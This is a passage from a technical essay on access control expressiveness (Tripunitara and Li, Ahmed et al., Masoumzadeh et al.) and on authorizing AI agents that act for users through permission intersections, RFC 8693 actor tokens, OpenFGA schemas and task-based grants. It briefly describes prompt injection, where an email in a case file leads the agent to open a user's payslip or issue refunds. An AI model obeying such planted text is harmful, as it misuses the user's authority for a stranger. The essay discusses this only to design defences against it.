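Cedar can follow relationships and OpenFGA can test amounts, so the three models might differ only in convenience. Researchers have tried to settle this with proofs about expressive power, a term with two senses. The first is the range of decisions a fixed policy can state. Plain RBAC is weak in this sense because it treats a $180 refund and an $18,000 refund the same. The second is the range of changes a system can make to its permissions, such as moving an account from Alice to Carol in one step. In *Decomposing, Comparing, and Synthesizing Access Control Expressiveness Simulations*, Garrison and Lee (2015) found that published comparisons differ so much in what they require that some results appear to contradict each other.

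### When one system can stand in for another

For the second sense, Tripunitara and Li, in *A Theory for Comparing the Expressive Power of Access Control Models*, treat an access control system as a machine that moves between states. They define a scheme as

⟨Γ, Q, ⊢, Ψ⟩,

where Γ is the set of states, Q is the set of questions someone can ask, and Ψ is the set of rules for changing state. The expression γ ⊢ q means that the answer to question q is yes in state γ. For Acme, a state is everything the engine stores today, a question could be "may Alice refund order-88?", and a rule for changing state could say who may reassign the account.

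To show that scheme B is at least as expressive as scheme A, a researcher maps A's states, rules and questions to B's. Tripunitara and Li's stricter test, which they call a state-matching reduction, has two requirements:

- For every state that A can reach, B can reach a state that gives the same answers to all of A's questions.
- For every state that B can reach, A can reach a state that gives the same answers.

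Without the second requirement, B could pass through a state in which someone has access that A would never allow. Tripunitara and Li prove that a mapping passes this test exactly when it preserves the answers to all questions about what can ever happen or must always hold, including questions that combine several facts, such as whether one agent could ever both request and approve a refund. A weaker test, called a reduction, allows a different matching state for each question, so it preserves only the answers to questions about a single fact.

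One proof compares HRU, a 1976 model that stores permissions in a table, with RT[ ], a simple language of statements about who belongs to which role. Suppose a company asks, for each of its many employees, whether the on-call role contains nobody except that person. While the role is empty, every answer is yes. Once Bob joins, only the answer for Bob can still be yes. RT[ ] makes this change in one step, so it never has a state in which, say, half the answers are yes.

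An HRU command can change only a limited number of answers at once, so if the company has enough employees, HRU must pass through a state in which some answers are no but at least two are still yes. RT[ ] has no matching state, so HRU fails the test, even though it can simulate any computer program. RT[ ] can't match HRU either, because an efficient algorithm can decide whether someone could ever obtain a given right in RT[ ], but no algorithm can decide this for every HRU system.

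The same test undermines earlier claims that RBAC is more expressive than discretionary access control (DAC), in which owners decide who may use their files. Tripunitara and Li compared a simple form of DAC that lets owners transfer ownership with RBAC under ARBAC97, a published set of rules for administering roles. RBAC passed the weaker test but not the stricter one. The earlier claims were based only on whether a program could use one system to implement the other. By that standard, even a very basic form of DAC can simulate RBAC, and almost any two models count as equally expressive. Tripunitara and Li's result applies to ARBAC97 and not to every RBAC system, because RBAC by itself doesn't specify who may change the roles.

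### Roles as attributes

ABAC can reproduce the access decisions that an RBAC policy can state. *A Unified Attribute-Based Access Control Model Covering DAC, MAC and RBAC* (Jin, Krishnan and Sandhu, 2012) defines ABACα, a small attribute model with "just sufficient" features to reproduce RBAC, DAC and mandatory access control, in which security labels such as "secret" determine who can read what.

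In ABACα, Alice has an attribute whose value is her set of roles. When she starts a session, the session gets a role attribute of its own, and a constraint limits it to roles that she holds or inherits. Each permission then has one policy. For reading a file, the policy could be

∃ r ∈ roles(session) such that r ∈ reader_roles(file),

which means that at least one active role is on the file's list.

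ABACα covers flat roles and role hierarchies, but Jin and colleagues leave extensions such as separation of duty for later work. Its access policies can only compare session attributes with object attributes, so they can't use the time of day or the amount of a refund. Reproducing RBAC therefore requires far fewer features than most people associate with ABAC.

### Attributes that point to other records

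Whether attributes can also reproduce relationships depends on what an attribute's value can be. Ahmed, Sandhu and Park (2017), in *Classifying and Comparing Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control*, distinguish plain values, such as an age, from entity values, which point to another person or object in the system. If order-88 has the Acme account as an attribute, and the account has its handlers as an attribute, a rule can chain the two:

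Alice ∈ handlers(account(order-88)).

This expression follows the same path as a relationship check. Ahmed and colleagues compare several versions of the two models:

| Values that attributes can have | Relationship graph | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain values | Basic | Neither can replace the other |
| Entities | Basic | Equal |
| Entities and plain values | With attributes on people and objects | Equal |
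| Entities | With attributes on links | The graph is more expressive |
| Records containing entities | With attributes on links | The attributes are more expressive |
| Records of both kinds | With records on people, objects and links | Equal |

The fourth row applies to Alice's refund limit, which belongs to her link with Acme and not to her or to Acme alone. An attribute can store the limit in a record such as (Acme, 200 dollars), but not if it contains only "Acme". Another result is that attributes can't reproduce a graph that gains new nodes if the set of possible values is fixed in advance. Acme's graph gains new nodes whenever a customer places an order.

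These are proof sketches. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to use Tripunitara and Li's framework because it requires fully specified models, and the results would hold only for those models. They also set aside differences between policy languages, which matter a good deal here. The chain above has two steps, but a folder rule that refers to itself can reach any depth. An attribute language can match that only if it can follow a link repeatedly, as Cedar's "in" operator does.

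Many attribute languages can't follow even one link. Bui and colleagues point out that XACML, an older standard for attribute policies, can store the identifier of a user's department but can't use it to look up facts about the department. Their language, ORAL, adds paths to attribute rules. An ORAL rule can let a doctor create a medical record if the patient has registered at the doctor's hospital. This requires comparing the ends of two paths, which they report none of the earlier relationship models they reviewed could do. Unlike ORAL, though, some of those models can follow a link any number of times.

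*Learning Attribute-Based and Relationship-Based Access Control Policies with Unknown Values* (Bui and Stoller, 2020) distinguishes ABAC from ReBAC only by path length. Limiting paths to one step turns the relationship language into an attribute language. On this view, the question of whether ABAC can express ReBAC is too vague to have one answer.

### Two friends in common

Relationship languages have gaps of their own. Fong and Siahaan (2011), in *Relationship-Based Access Control Policies and Their Policy Languages*, examined the modal logic that Fong had proposed for relationship policies. They argue that relationships combine in more ways than ordinary properties do, since "friend" can give "friend of a friend", while properties such as "manager" and "employee" combine only through "and", "or" and "not". Yet the language can't say "we have at least two friends in common". An obvious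 attempt is

⟨friend⟩⟨friend⟩ a ∧ ⟨friend⟩⟨friend⟩ a,

where a stands for the person requesting access. Each half says that the owner has a friend who is a friend of the requester. But one common friend makes both halves true, so the formula says no more than either half alone.

Fong and Siahaan add a form of "and" whose two halves must refer to different people. They prove that the extended language can express every policy in a large class they call finitary relational policies. Zanzibar's intersection cannot require different people, because intersecting a set with itself changes nothing. A general rule that two different managers must vouch for a contractor therefore needs another program to count the managers.

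### Six ways to combine rules

The method an engine uses to combine its rules also affects what a policy can state. *Expressiveness and Convertibility of Rule-Based Access Control Policies* (Masoumzadeh, Narendran and Iyer, 2026) proves which policies each of several methods can state. It treats every condition as true or false, regardless of how the engine evaluates it, so a condition could test an attribute ("the case is open") or a relationship ("the user handles this account"). The paper therefore compares rule structures, not ABAC with ReBAC. In its survey, the attribute model HGABAC has the same rule structure as Fong and Siahaan's relationship language.

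With n conditions, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, called minterms. Three conditions give eight. Two policies are equivalent if they permit the same minterms, however different their rules look. The paper orders minterms by their true conditions: m₁ ≤ m₂ if every condition that is true in m₁ is also true in m₂. A set M of permitted minterms can then have one of several shapes:

- M is upward-closed if, whenever it contains m₁ and m₁ ≤ m₂, it also contains m₂. Making another condition true never removes permission.
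- M is downward-closed if, whenever it contains m₂ and m₁ ≤ m₂, it also contains m₁. Making another condition true never adds permission.
- M is convex if, whenever it contains m₁ and m₃ and m₁ ≤ m₂ ≤ m₃, it also contains m₂. It has no gaps.
- M is co-convex if the minterms it leaves out form a convex set.

The paper studies six models. In all six, a rule joins its conditions with "and". Only the first allows negated conditions, such as "the case is not open", and it has no deny rules. The other five have both permit and deny rules.

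| Model | If no rule matches | If permit and deny rules both match | Policies it can state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Deny | Can't happen | All |
| DDFA | Deny | First matching rule wins | All |
| DDDO | Deny | Deny wins | Convex |
| DPPO | Permit | Permit wins | Co-convex |
| DDPO | Deny | Permit wins | Upward-closed |
| DPDO | Permit | Deny wins | Downward-closed |

Each model can state every policy of the kind listed, and no others. Making conditions true one at a time shows why this holds for DDDO. A rule with only positive conditions keeps matching once it starts to match. The decision can therefore change from deny to permit when a permit rule matches, and back to deny when a deny rule matches. It then stays at deny because the deny rule overrides any permit rule.

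Deny rules have no effect in DDPO, because any permit rule overrides them and the answer is deny anyway when no permit rule applies. Permit rules likewise have no effect in DPDO. The only policies that both models can express are "permit everything" and "deny everything". DDDO and DPPO can each express every policy that DDPO or DPDO can, but they have no other policies in common. Negation and DDFA are more expressive than all four.

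The results also show that deny rules add no expressive power to a language that already has negated conditions. Deny rules may still be useful, for example when a security team wants a prohibition that no other team's rule can override. But Masoumzadeh and colleagues warn that extra features make policies more complicated and mistakes more likely.

### People freely, agents only with approval

Masoumzadeh and colleagues don't discuss agents, but their theorem applies to a rule that a company might well want: people may call a tool freely, while agents need the user's approval. Suppose the engine has three conditions: "user may do this", "an agent is calling" and "user approved". Three of the eight minterms are enough to show the problem:

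| User may do this | An agent is calling | User approved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | False | Permit |
| True | True | False | Deny |
| True | True | True | Permit |

Each row has one more true condition than the row above. The first and last rows are in the permitted set and the middle one isn't, so the set is not convex. DDDO, which denies by default and lets denials override permits, can't express this policy using positive conditions.

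Rules that permit calls the user may make and deny calls from agents block helper even after Alice approves. Adding a permit rule for approved calls doesn't help, because the denial overrides it, and removing the denial lets helper act without approval. DPPO can't express the policy either. If all three conditions are false, the answer should be deny. Making "user may do this" true changes it to permit, and then making "an agent is calling" true as well changes it back to deny, so the denied minterms have a gap too.

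The company has at least three ways to fix this:

1. **Negation.** Permit if the user may do this and an agent is not calling. Also permit if the user may do this and has approved.
2. **Ordered rules.** First, permit if the user may do this and has approved. Second, deny if an agent is calling. Third, permit if the user may do this. The first rule that matches decides.
3. **A new positive condition.** Permit if the user may do this and a person is calling. Also permit if the user may do this and has approved.

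Cedar denies by default and its prohibitions override permissions, as in DDDO, but it also allows negated conditions, so the first repair works there. The second repair depends on the order of the rules. Moving the second rule to the top stops helper from acting even with approval, and moving the third rule to the top lets helper act without approval.

The third repair is consistent with the theorem because the theorem applies to a fixed set of conditions, and the repair adds a new one, "a person is calling". With that condition available, the policy becomes upward-closed and needs no denials. It gives the right answers as long as exactly one of "a person is calling" and "an agent is calling" is true, which another part of the system must guarantee.

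The repairs also behave differently when information is missing. Suppose a faulty gateway doesn't report the caller's type, and the engine treats every unreported condition as false. Under the first two repairs, helper passes as a person and needs no approval. Under the third, the engine denies the call unless Alice has approved it. Bui and Stoller describe the general danger that an engine that treats an unknown condition as false also treats that condition's negation as true. They use a third truth value, "unknown", whose negation is also unknown, and deny access if the final result is unknown. This makes the first repair safe too, but only in an engine that supports the third value.

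### Converting a policy to another engine

A company that changes engines may want to know whether its existing policy fits the new one, since an engine that is less expressive in general may still be able to express that policy. For a policy written in the negation model or DDFA, Masoumzadeh and colleagues prove that deciding whether it fits any of the four weaker models is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

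It's easy to check an example that rules out a conversion. For DDDO, three minterms like those in the table are enough. The hard part is confirming that no such example exists. To prove this, the paper takes an arbitrary formula Ψ, written as an "or" of "and" clauses, adds two new conditions c₁ and c₂, and permits a request in three cases:

- c₁ and c₂ are both true.
- c₁ and c₂ are both false.
- Ψ is true.

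If Ψ is always true, the policy permits everything, which can be written in DDDO. If some combination of Ψ's own conditions makes it false, then holding that combination fixed while making c₁ and c₂ true one after the other changes the decision from permit to deny and back to permit, so the policy isn't convex. A fast test for conversion would therefore quickly determine whether a given formula of this kind is always true, which is a co-NP-complete problem.

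Conversions among the four weaker models are much easier to test, taking time polynomial in the size of the policy. For example, a DDDO policy converts to DDPO only if it has no deny rules or permits nothing. The hard cases may also be manageable in practice. In earlier work, the same group and a coauthor used SAT solvers (programs that search for values that make a logical formula true) to convert negation policies to DDDO in reasonable time.

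### Monotone policies and exclusion

A policy is monotone, or upward-closed, if adding a fact can never take permission away. In Zanzibar, union, intersection and links to parent folders all have this property. If a schema uses only these, adding a tuple can grant access but can't remove it. A missing tuple can then only cause a wrongful refusal, so a company worried about unauthorized access only has to watch who can add tuples.

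Exclusion changes this, because in a rule such as "viewer but not blocked", adding a "blocked" tuple removes access and deleting one restores it. The company then has to control deletions as carefully as additions. An agent with permission to clean up old records could open a confidential file to someone by deleting a "blocked" tuple that looked out of date.

With two exclusions, one inside the other, a relationship schema can also state the rule about people and agents. In OpenFGA's notation, the important lines would be:

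```
define restricted: agent but not approved
define can_call: allowed but not restricted
```

If a caller is in the "allowed" set, adding it to "agent" removes its permission, and then adding it to "approved" restores the permission. Each exclusion reverses the effect of the one inside it, much as a later rule in an ordered list applies to the cases that earlier rules left undecided.

A policy can be non-monotone without containing the word "not". Fong and Siahaan give the example of granting access to someone who is the owner's only child. The formula is

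⟨child⟩ a ∧ [child] a,

which says that the requester is a child of the owner and that every child of the owner is the requester. A second child ends the first one's access. A company that lets Alice close the Acme account only while she is its sole handler has the same kind of rule. "Every handler is Alice" is equivalent to "no handler is anyone else", so there is a negation hidden in "every".

Tripunitara and Li use "monotonic" differently, to describe a scheme in which the answer to a question stays yes once it becomes yes. A Zanzibar schema without exclusion isn't monotonic in this sense, because an administrator can still delete Alice's tuple.

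The ability to check that someone lacks a right also affects what a system can simulate. TAM and ATAM are two access-table schemes, and only ATAM's commands can make this check. An earlier paper had found the two equal in expressive power. Tripunitara and Li prove that, under their stricter test, TAM can't match ATAM once the questions considered include whether a right is missing.

### Equal power, unequal size and cost

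Proving that a policy can be expressed in a model may reveal little about how long the policy will be. Masoumzadeh and colleagues prove that ordered rules can express any policy by writing one rule for each minterm. With 20 conditions, that makes 1,048,576 rules. Most real policies need far fewer, but some are short in one model and very long in another.

Suppose a company permits any call the user may make, unless both conditions in any of ten pairs are true. One pair could be "the caller requested this refund" and "the caller is approving it". DDDO needs one permit rule and ten deny rules. In the negation model, each permit rule must require one condition from every pair to be false, so covering every combination takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules. The negation model can express more policies than DDDO, but it needs about 93 times as many rules for this one. A language that allows "or" inside a rule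 avoids this increase.

Finding a short policy can be hard even when one exists. Bui and colleagues show that deriving the most concise relationship policy from existing permissions is NP-hard. They tested two approximate methods on two large case studies by generating access lists from a known policy and trying to recover the policy from them. The recovered policies were on average 84% and 91% similar to a simplified version of the original.

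Models with equal expressive power can also differ in speed. Ahmed and colleagues describe two ways for attributes to reproduce a chain of relationships. The engine can follow the chain at every check, or the system can store the result as an attribute such as order.handlers, as Leopard does for groups. Storing the result speeds up checks but slows down changes. The system must also record every route when it stores a result. If Alice is connected to John through both Amy and Carol, and the system records only the route through Amy, it may wrongly drop John when Amy's link to him ends. Ahmed and colleagues expect a mix of the two methods to work best in most systems. For example, an attribute that stores two steps can cover four if the engine follows it twice.

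Tripunitara and Li describe a similar trade-off between roles and a table of individual permissions. Giving Alice a role with 500 permissions takes one change, while granting them in a table takes 500. But checking whether she has a particular permission takes only one lookup in the table, while a role system may have to search through her roles. They therefore reject limits on the number of steps one system may use to simulate another.

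Jin and colleagues warn that the flexibility of attributes makes policies harder to write and understand than those of the older models. Even if a company reproduces its old roles exactly in an attribute engine, an auditor has to read all the policies and constraints to confirm that nothing else affects access. Garrison and Lee recommend that an organization first write down what its application needs and then look for systems expressive enough to meet those needs, because the most expressive system may not be the most suitable.

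## Representing an agent that acts for a user

The proofs about expressive power concern one requester at a time. When the helper agent issues a refund for Alice, there are two requesters, and the company has to decide how their permissions combine before it can write the rule in any of the three models.

### Four ways to combine permissions

Let P(Alice) be the set of calls Alice may make, and P(helper) the set of calls the company lets helper make. "Helper acts for Alice" can then mean four things:

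- Helper counts as Alice and may make any call in P(Alice).
- Helper has only its own permissions, P(helper).
- Helper has the union, P(Alice) ∪ P(helper), so a call passes if either of them may make it.
- Helper has the intersection, P(Alice) ∩ P(helper), so a call passes only if both of them may make it.

Suppose helper works for the whole support team, so the company lets it read files and issue refunds for every customer. Alice doesn't handle Delta, the customer that placed order-91. She can open her own payslip, but helper has no permission to read payslips.

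| Call | As Alice | Own permissions | Union | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_document(case-file) | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| issue_refund(order-88, 180 dollars) | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| issue_refund(order-91, 180 dollars) | Deny | **Allow** | **Allow** | Deny |
| read_document(alice-payslip) | Allow | Deny | Allow | Deny |

Both calls in the Acme complaint succeed under all four designs, so a test of ordinary work wouldn't show which one the developers had built. The refund on order-91 is an example of the confused deputy problem, and it succeeds if helper uses its own permissions or the union of its own and the user's.

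If the system treats helper as Alice, helper can't give her access she lacks, but an email in the case file could still lead it to open her payslip, using her authority for a stranger. The intersection of their permissions blocks that call. It doesn't block a refund on order-88 prompted by the same email, because Alice and helper are both allowed to make that call.

*RFC 8693*, the standard for exchanging one access token for another, uses "impersonation" for the case where helper counts as Alice. A service that receives an impersonation token can't tell helper from Alice. The token can still be narrow in scope or expire quickly, which might keep helper away from the payslip, but the service would record the refund as Alice's. With delegation, helper keeps a separate identity and the token names both helper and Alice.

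Hardy's compiler had the union of its user's authority and its own. Hardy says the company first tried to fix this with a system call that let the compiler "switch hats" and choose which authority to use for each file. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and things other than files also needed protecting.

An agent with the union of its own and the user's permissions would have to choose whose authority to use for each call, and a language model would make that choice. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026), which concerns agents that serve many customers of one service, argues that a security argument can't depend on the model choosing correctly. Even if the model passes many tests, they only put an upper bound on how often it fails. An agent with the intersection of the two sets of permissions doesn't have to make this choice.

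### The intersection rule

The full rule has three parts:

allow(call) is true exactly when call ∈ P(Alice), call ∈ P(helper), and Alice has delegated to helper.

The third part keeps an agent that Alice has never used from acting in her name.

Companies used this rule for ordinary applications before they used it for agents. In Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy*, an application has permission to update every employee's profile, but a person using it still can't update anyone else's. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) applies the rule to agents. In its demo, an employee with access to Finance and Admin can open three of five documents, including a public one. The employee then delegates to an agent with access to Finance and Engineering. Only Finance is on both lists, so the agent can open two documents, the financial report and the public one.

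Red Hat compares departments, which is too coarse once agents can do more than read. If Alice may read and edit a file, and helper may read and delete it, both can access the file but reading is the only action they share. The comparison has to cover the whole call, including the action and any amount. If Alice's refund limit is 200 dollars and helper's is 150, a 180-dollar refund fails because it exceeds helper's limit.

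### Roles held by both

In RBAC, the company can limit helper's session to roles that Alice and helper both hold:

roles(s) ⊆ roles(Alice) ∩ roles(helper).

Suppose roles list individual records, and each of the 40 accounts has a handler role. Helper holds all 40 handler roles. Alice holds acme-handler, birch-handler and employee, and the employee role lets her open her payslip. The session can activate only the two roles they share, acme-handler and birch-handler. The engine therefore allows both calls for Acme and denies the refund on order-91 and access to the payslip.

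This works only if the company gives people and agents the same roles. If helper instead holds a single role called complaint-settler, it shares no role with Alice, and the session can do nothing, even though complaint-settler and acme-handler both permit the refund. In general,

permissions(shared roles) ⊆ shared permissions,

so comparing roles can refuse too much but never allows too much. The comparison also has to include inherited roles, or a team leader whose senior role sits above acme-handler would share nothing with helper.

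Checking Alice's roles and helper's roles separately avoids these problems but, as with the 125 roles, requires a program outside the RBAC model to combine the results.

### The actor claim

An attribute rule needs separate attributes for the user and the agent, and an access token can supply both names. Under RFC 8693, helper's software sends the authorization server two tokens, one that identifies Alice and one that identifies helper. The server validates them and can issue a new token with these fields, which the standard calls claims:

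```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://refunds.example.com",
  "exp": 1796480000,
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "helper" }
}
```

The outer `sub` (subject) identifies the user, and `act` (actor) identifies whoever is acting for her. Alice's original token can also contain a `may_act` claim naming helper, and the server can use this claim to decide whether to issue the combined token. If helper's software sends only Alice's token, the server can issue only an impersonation token, not a delegation token.

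The gateway can then look up attributes for both names, and the refund rule becomes:

permit issue_refund if order.account ∈ user.accounts ∧ order.case_status = open ∧ call.amount ≤ user.refund_limit ∧ issue_refund ∈ actor.tools ∧ call.amount ≤ actor.refund_limit ∧ actor ∈ user.agents

The first three conditions cover Alice's authority, the next two cover helper's, and the last covers the delegation. Helper's limits apply to every order here because the company lets it work for all customers.

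The token doesn't by itself limit helper to the permissions that both it and Alice have. If a developer checks only the user's attributes, helper gets all of Alice's permissions, and if the developer checks only the actor's, helper gets all of its own, even any that Alice lacks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) likewise points out that when a token lists a series of agents, recording who passed authority to whom doesn't narrow that authority.

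If a faulty gateway drops the `act` claim from helper's token, the refund service treats helper as a person and gives it all of Alice's authority. The company can reduce this risk by having the service accept tokens without an `act` claim only from the application that people use.

Developers also disagree about which token field should identify the user and which the agent. Red Hat follows the pattern of RFC 8693, but its sample token puts the agent in the outer `sub` and the user inside `act`, the reverse of the standard. A policy engine that follows the standard would look up the agent's customer accounts and find none, and its log would show the user acting for the agent. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because existing specifications define neither a consistent format across token types nor a way to classify the actor.

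### Agents as principals in a graph

OpenFGA's *Modeling Agents as Principals* adds an `agent` type beside `user` and allows it in whichever relations an agent should hold. In its example, an agent named triage-bot becomes a member of one project in an issue tracker. Like a human member, it can read every issue in that project but can't edit or delete them. OpenFGA advises companies to grant access to single projects where they can, and not to use grants that cover all agents.

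For Acme, a short schema on this pattern could be:

```
model
  schema 1.1

type agent

type user
  relations
    define can_act_on_behalf_of: [agent]

type account
  relations
    define handler: [user, agent]

type document
  relations
    define account: [account]
    define can_read: handler from account

type order
  relations
    define account: [account]
    define can_refund: handler from account
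```

The relation `can_act_on_behalf_of` is OpenFGA's name for an explicit delegation that someone can revoke. The company stores these tuples:

```
account:acme#handler@user:alice
account:acme#handler@agent:helper
account:delta#handler@agent:helper
user:alice#can_act_on_behalf_of@agent:helper
document:case-file#account@account:acme
order:order-88#account@account:acme
order:order-91#account@account:delta
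```

When helper asks to refund order-88, the gateway checks both principals and then the delegation:

- CHECK(user:alice, order:order-88#can_refund)
- CHECK(agent:helper, order:order-88#can_refund)
- CHECK(agent:helper, user:alice#can_act_on_behalf_of)

All three are true. The same checks apply to reading the case file, using `can_read` on the document. For order-91, the check on Alice fails. The schema leaves out the condition for the 200-dollar limit.

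OpenFGA suggests sending the checks on the user and the agent in a batch. The gateway still has to combine the answers, and if a programmer has it accept the call when either check passes, the agent gets the union of the user's permissions and its own.

The company could instead put the whole intersection into the schema, so that one check is enough. The obvious attempt gives each account a list of handlers and a list of permitted agents, with this rule:

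`define can_refund: permitted_agent and can_act_on_behalf_of from handler`

An agent passes the check if it may work on the account and acts for any of the account's handlers, even one who didn't make the request. Suppose Erin handles the Delta account, and she and Alice both use the agent helper. When Alice asks helper to refund order-91, the check passes because helper also acts for Erin, and Alice gets a refund she had no right to request. The rule is safe only for an agent with a single user.

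A safer version has an object for each pair of user and agent:

```
type pairing

type user
  relations
    define delegate: [pairing]

type agent
  relations
    define worker: [pairing]

type account
  relations
    define handler: [user]
    define permitted_agent: [agent]
    define can_refund: delegate from handler and worker from permitted_agent
```

Two tuples connect `pairing:alice-helper` to Alice and to helper, and the gateway checks the pairing instead of checking Alice or helper separately. The pairing can reach Acme through both Alice and helper, but it can't reach Delta because Erin's only delegate is `pairing:erin-helper`. The program that creates pairings must connect each one to exactly one user and one agent. If it connected a pairing to both Alice and Erin, the agent could use that pairing to reach both users' accounts.

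With 500 employees and five agents, this takes at most 2,500 pairings and 5,000 tuples, which is small for a graph engine. A single rule also helps with list queries, because the engine can directly list what the pairing can reach. With separate checks, the gateway has to fetch one list for Alice and another for helper, then keep what appears in both.

### Revoking helper, and recording who did what

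All three encodings depend on helper having its own identity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) requires this. One practical reason is that the company may need to shut helper down while Alice keeps working.

| Need | RBAC | ABAC | ReBAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop helper for everyone | Remove helper's roles | Empty its list of tools | Delete its account tuples |
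| Stop helper only for Alice | Add a record outside the model | Remove helper from user.agents | Delete the delegation or pairing |
| Name both in the log | Add the second name to the session | Log both names from the token | Link the checks, or look up the pairing |
| Serve many users | One session per user | One token per user | One delegation or pairing per user |

None of the changes in the first two rows affects Alice's own access. RBAC has trouble with the second row because user assignment connects people to roles, and no relation in the standard connects Alice to helper. The company can end the current session but needs another record to prevent the next one. Relationship graphs handle this best because the delegation is one tuple, which Alice could delete herself. In every model, a token that helper already has may keep working for a while.

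Microsoft (2026), in its advice on least privilege for agents, recommends logging the agent's identity, the role and scope it used, the resource, the action, the time and the user it acted for. It also recommends an identifier that links the agent's request to the tool call and to the system that carried it out. A relationship engine needs such an identifier if the gateway runs separate checks, because each check names only one principal. If the company uses pairings, it has to keep old ones on record, or its logs will contain names that nobody can trace.

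If helper uses Alice's login, more logging at the refund service won't distinguish its refunds from hers. AWS warns against this and against sharing one service account among several agents, which leaves investigators unable to tell the agents apart.

An agent in a group chat adds a difficulty that none of the encodings solves. Suppose Alice and Erin are both in the channel, and Alice asks helper to summarize the Acme case file. The intersection allows the call, helper posts the summary, and Erin reads it. To prevent this, the company could limit helper to what everyone present may read:

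P(helper) ∩ P(Alice) ∩ P(Erin) ∩ …

In a channel of 30 people, that may leave very little. Helper could also send the summary to Alice privately.

### Should an agent have permissions its user lacks?

Slack's *Agent design*, guidance for developers building agents for the workplace chat service, says an agent shouldn't read or use anything the person invoking it couldn't open. Red Hat goes further and denies any agent request with no user behind it. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* argues that treating an agent as an ordinary background service leaves the user out of the access decision, so people can get the agent to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. Okta and Red Hat both sell products in this area, but the argument follows from the table of four meanings.

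Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent that works in shared Slack channels, acts under its own identity rather than a user's. *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two reasons. When several people direct one agent, no single person's permissions are always the right ones to use. An agent may also carry out scheduled work long after the person who set it up has logged off.

In channels, Claude has its own accounts, and an administrator decides what they can access from each channel. A member who can't open a code repository can ask Claude to read it if the administrator has given the channel access to that repository. In direct messages, Claude uses the person's own accounts.

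Because Claude has no personal credentials in the channel, it doesn't expose anyone's private documents there. Revoking Claude's identity ends its access everywhere that identity was used. Anthropic adds that access doesn't depend on who asks, which makes the agent predictable.

Under the definition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, however, the agent is a confused deputy when it reads the repository for that member, because it has access and the member doesn't. Anthropic's design avoids that label only if being in the channel counts as permission to read the repository through Claude. The administrator can reasonably choose that policy, but then whoever adds people to the channel also gives them access to code, and the repository's own access list won't show that access.

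Borah argues in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks* that a separate agent identity shows who acted but not who authorized the action or who should see the result. Anthropic limits the problem by letting administrators restrict who can use Claude and set a channel's access to suit its least-privileged member. In June 2026 it announced plans to also check that both the channel and the requesting user have permission, which would limit Claude to the intersection of their permissions.

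Scheduled jobs are the best case for giving an agent its own authority. Suppose helper searches all 40 accounts every night for unanswered complaints. No employee handles all the accounts, so running the job as Alice would miss most of the complaints, and the job would break when she changed teams. The company can instead give the job its own identity, with permission to read only complaint dates.

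Keycard's *The Missing Principal in Your Slack Agent* recommends that an agent use the requester's authority when a person asks for something and its own authority for scheduled work. Microsoft's identity service, Entra, supports both. An agent that schedules Alice's meetings can manage only her calendar, while one that draws organization charts can have its own permission to read every employee's profile. Entra does not allow any agent to have permission to edit every account, even if an administrator approves.

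The strict position also rules out too much of the work that a person starts. Hardy's compiler, for example, used its own authority to save usage statistics. Helper could use its own authority to write to a usage log that Alice can't edit, because the operator fixes where the entry goes and Alice gains nothing from it. A refund is different because Alice, or a stranger who sends an email, can choose which order is refunded.

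The company can assign an authority to each tool in the gateway, where the model can't change it. Helper would use its own permissions for the usage log, and only the permissions it shares with the user (the intersection) for refunds. If Alice can reply to the nightly job's report and ask for more, the gateway has to switch that session to the intersection before it handles her request, because otherwise she would be using the job's permissions.

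## Tasks, sessions and chains of agents

The permissions that Alice and the agent helper share cover every Acme and Birch order at any hour, whatever Alice has asked for. Even if she only wants a summary of the Acme case file, helper can still issue refunds, and an email in the file could prompt it to do so. A standing grant stays in force between jobs, so it has to be broad enough for every job the agent might do.

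Under task-based authorization, an agent starts with no permissions and gets only those the current task needs. In a relationship graph, the task is an object linked to a user, an agent and some tools, and the application deletes these links when the task ends.

### A task from grant to deletion

OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents* builds up such a design in steps. Applied to the Acme complaint, the application creates an object called `task:t1` and stores tuples like these:

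```
agent:helper#task@task:t1
tool:read_document#can_call@task:t1
tool_resource:issue_refund/order-88#can_call@task:t1
```

A `tool_resource` is a single target of a tool, such as one Slack channel or, in this example, one order. A grant on the whole tool covers all its targets. The gateway can supply the link between a target and its tool as a contextual tuple, so the company doesn't have to store a tuple for every order.

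When helper calls issue_refund, the gateway runs CHECK(task:t1, tool_resource:issue_refund/order-88#can_call). The subject of this check is the task, so another agent could pass it by presenting the same task number. To prevent this, OpenFGA adds a second requirement to the rule:

`define can_call: [task] and task from calling_agent`

The gateway names the calling agent in a contextual tuple, and the engine allows the call only if a stored tuple links that agent to t1.

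If helper needs a tool that the task doesn't include, the application can ask Alice. Her answer determines who receives the grant:

| Alice's answer | Subject of the new tuple |
|---|---|
| Allow for this task | `task:t1` |
| Allow for this session | `session:s1#task` |
| Always allow | `agent:helper#task` |

Answering "Always allow" restores the standing grant. That grant covers every task helper works on, so if Alice and Bob both use helper, Alice's answer also lets helper use the tool for Bob's tasks.

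A condition can make a grant expire or limit how many times the agent can call a tool. The application has to count the calls and send the count to OpenFGA, which compares it with the limit. If the limit is one and the agent makes two calls at the same time, the application could send a count of zero for both, and both would be allowed, unless it handles them one at a time.

When the task is complete, the application deletes the task's tuples. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* warns that the permissions remain in force if this deletion fails, which is a good reason to give them an expiry time as well.

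None of these tuples establishes that Alice may refund order-88. OpenFGA therefore calls for a separate check on the user, because otherwise a task could let helper do something that Alice may not.

Auth0 uses a similar model but makes the agent the subject of the final check. Suppose helper has a task from Alice that allows only reading and a task from Bob that allows refunds. If helper tries to issue a refund during Alice's task, the engine looks for any task that lets helper call issue_refund and finds Bob's. Auth0's example also checks that the right user started the task, but Alice did start hers, so that check passes too and the refund is allowed. Making the task the subject of the final check avoids this.

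### Writing tuples from a user's prompt

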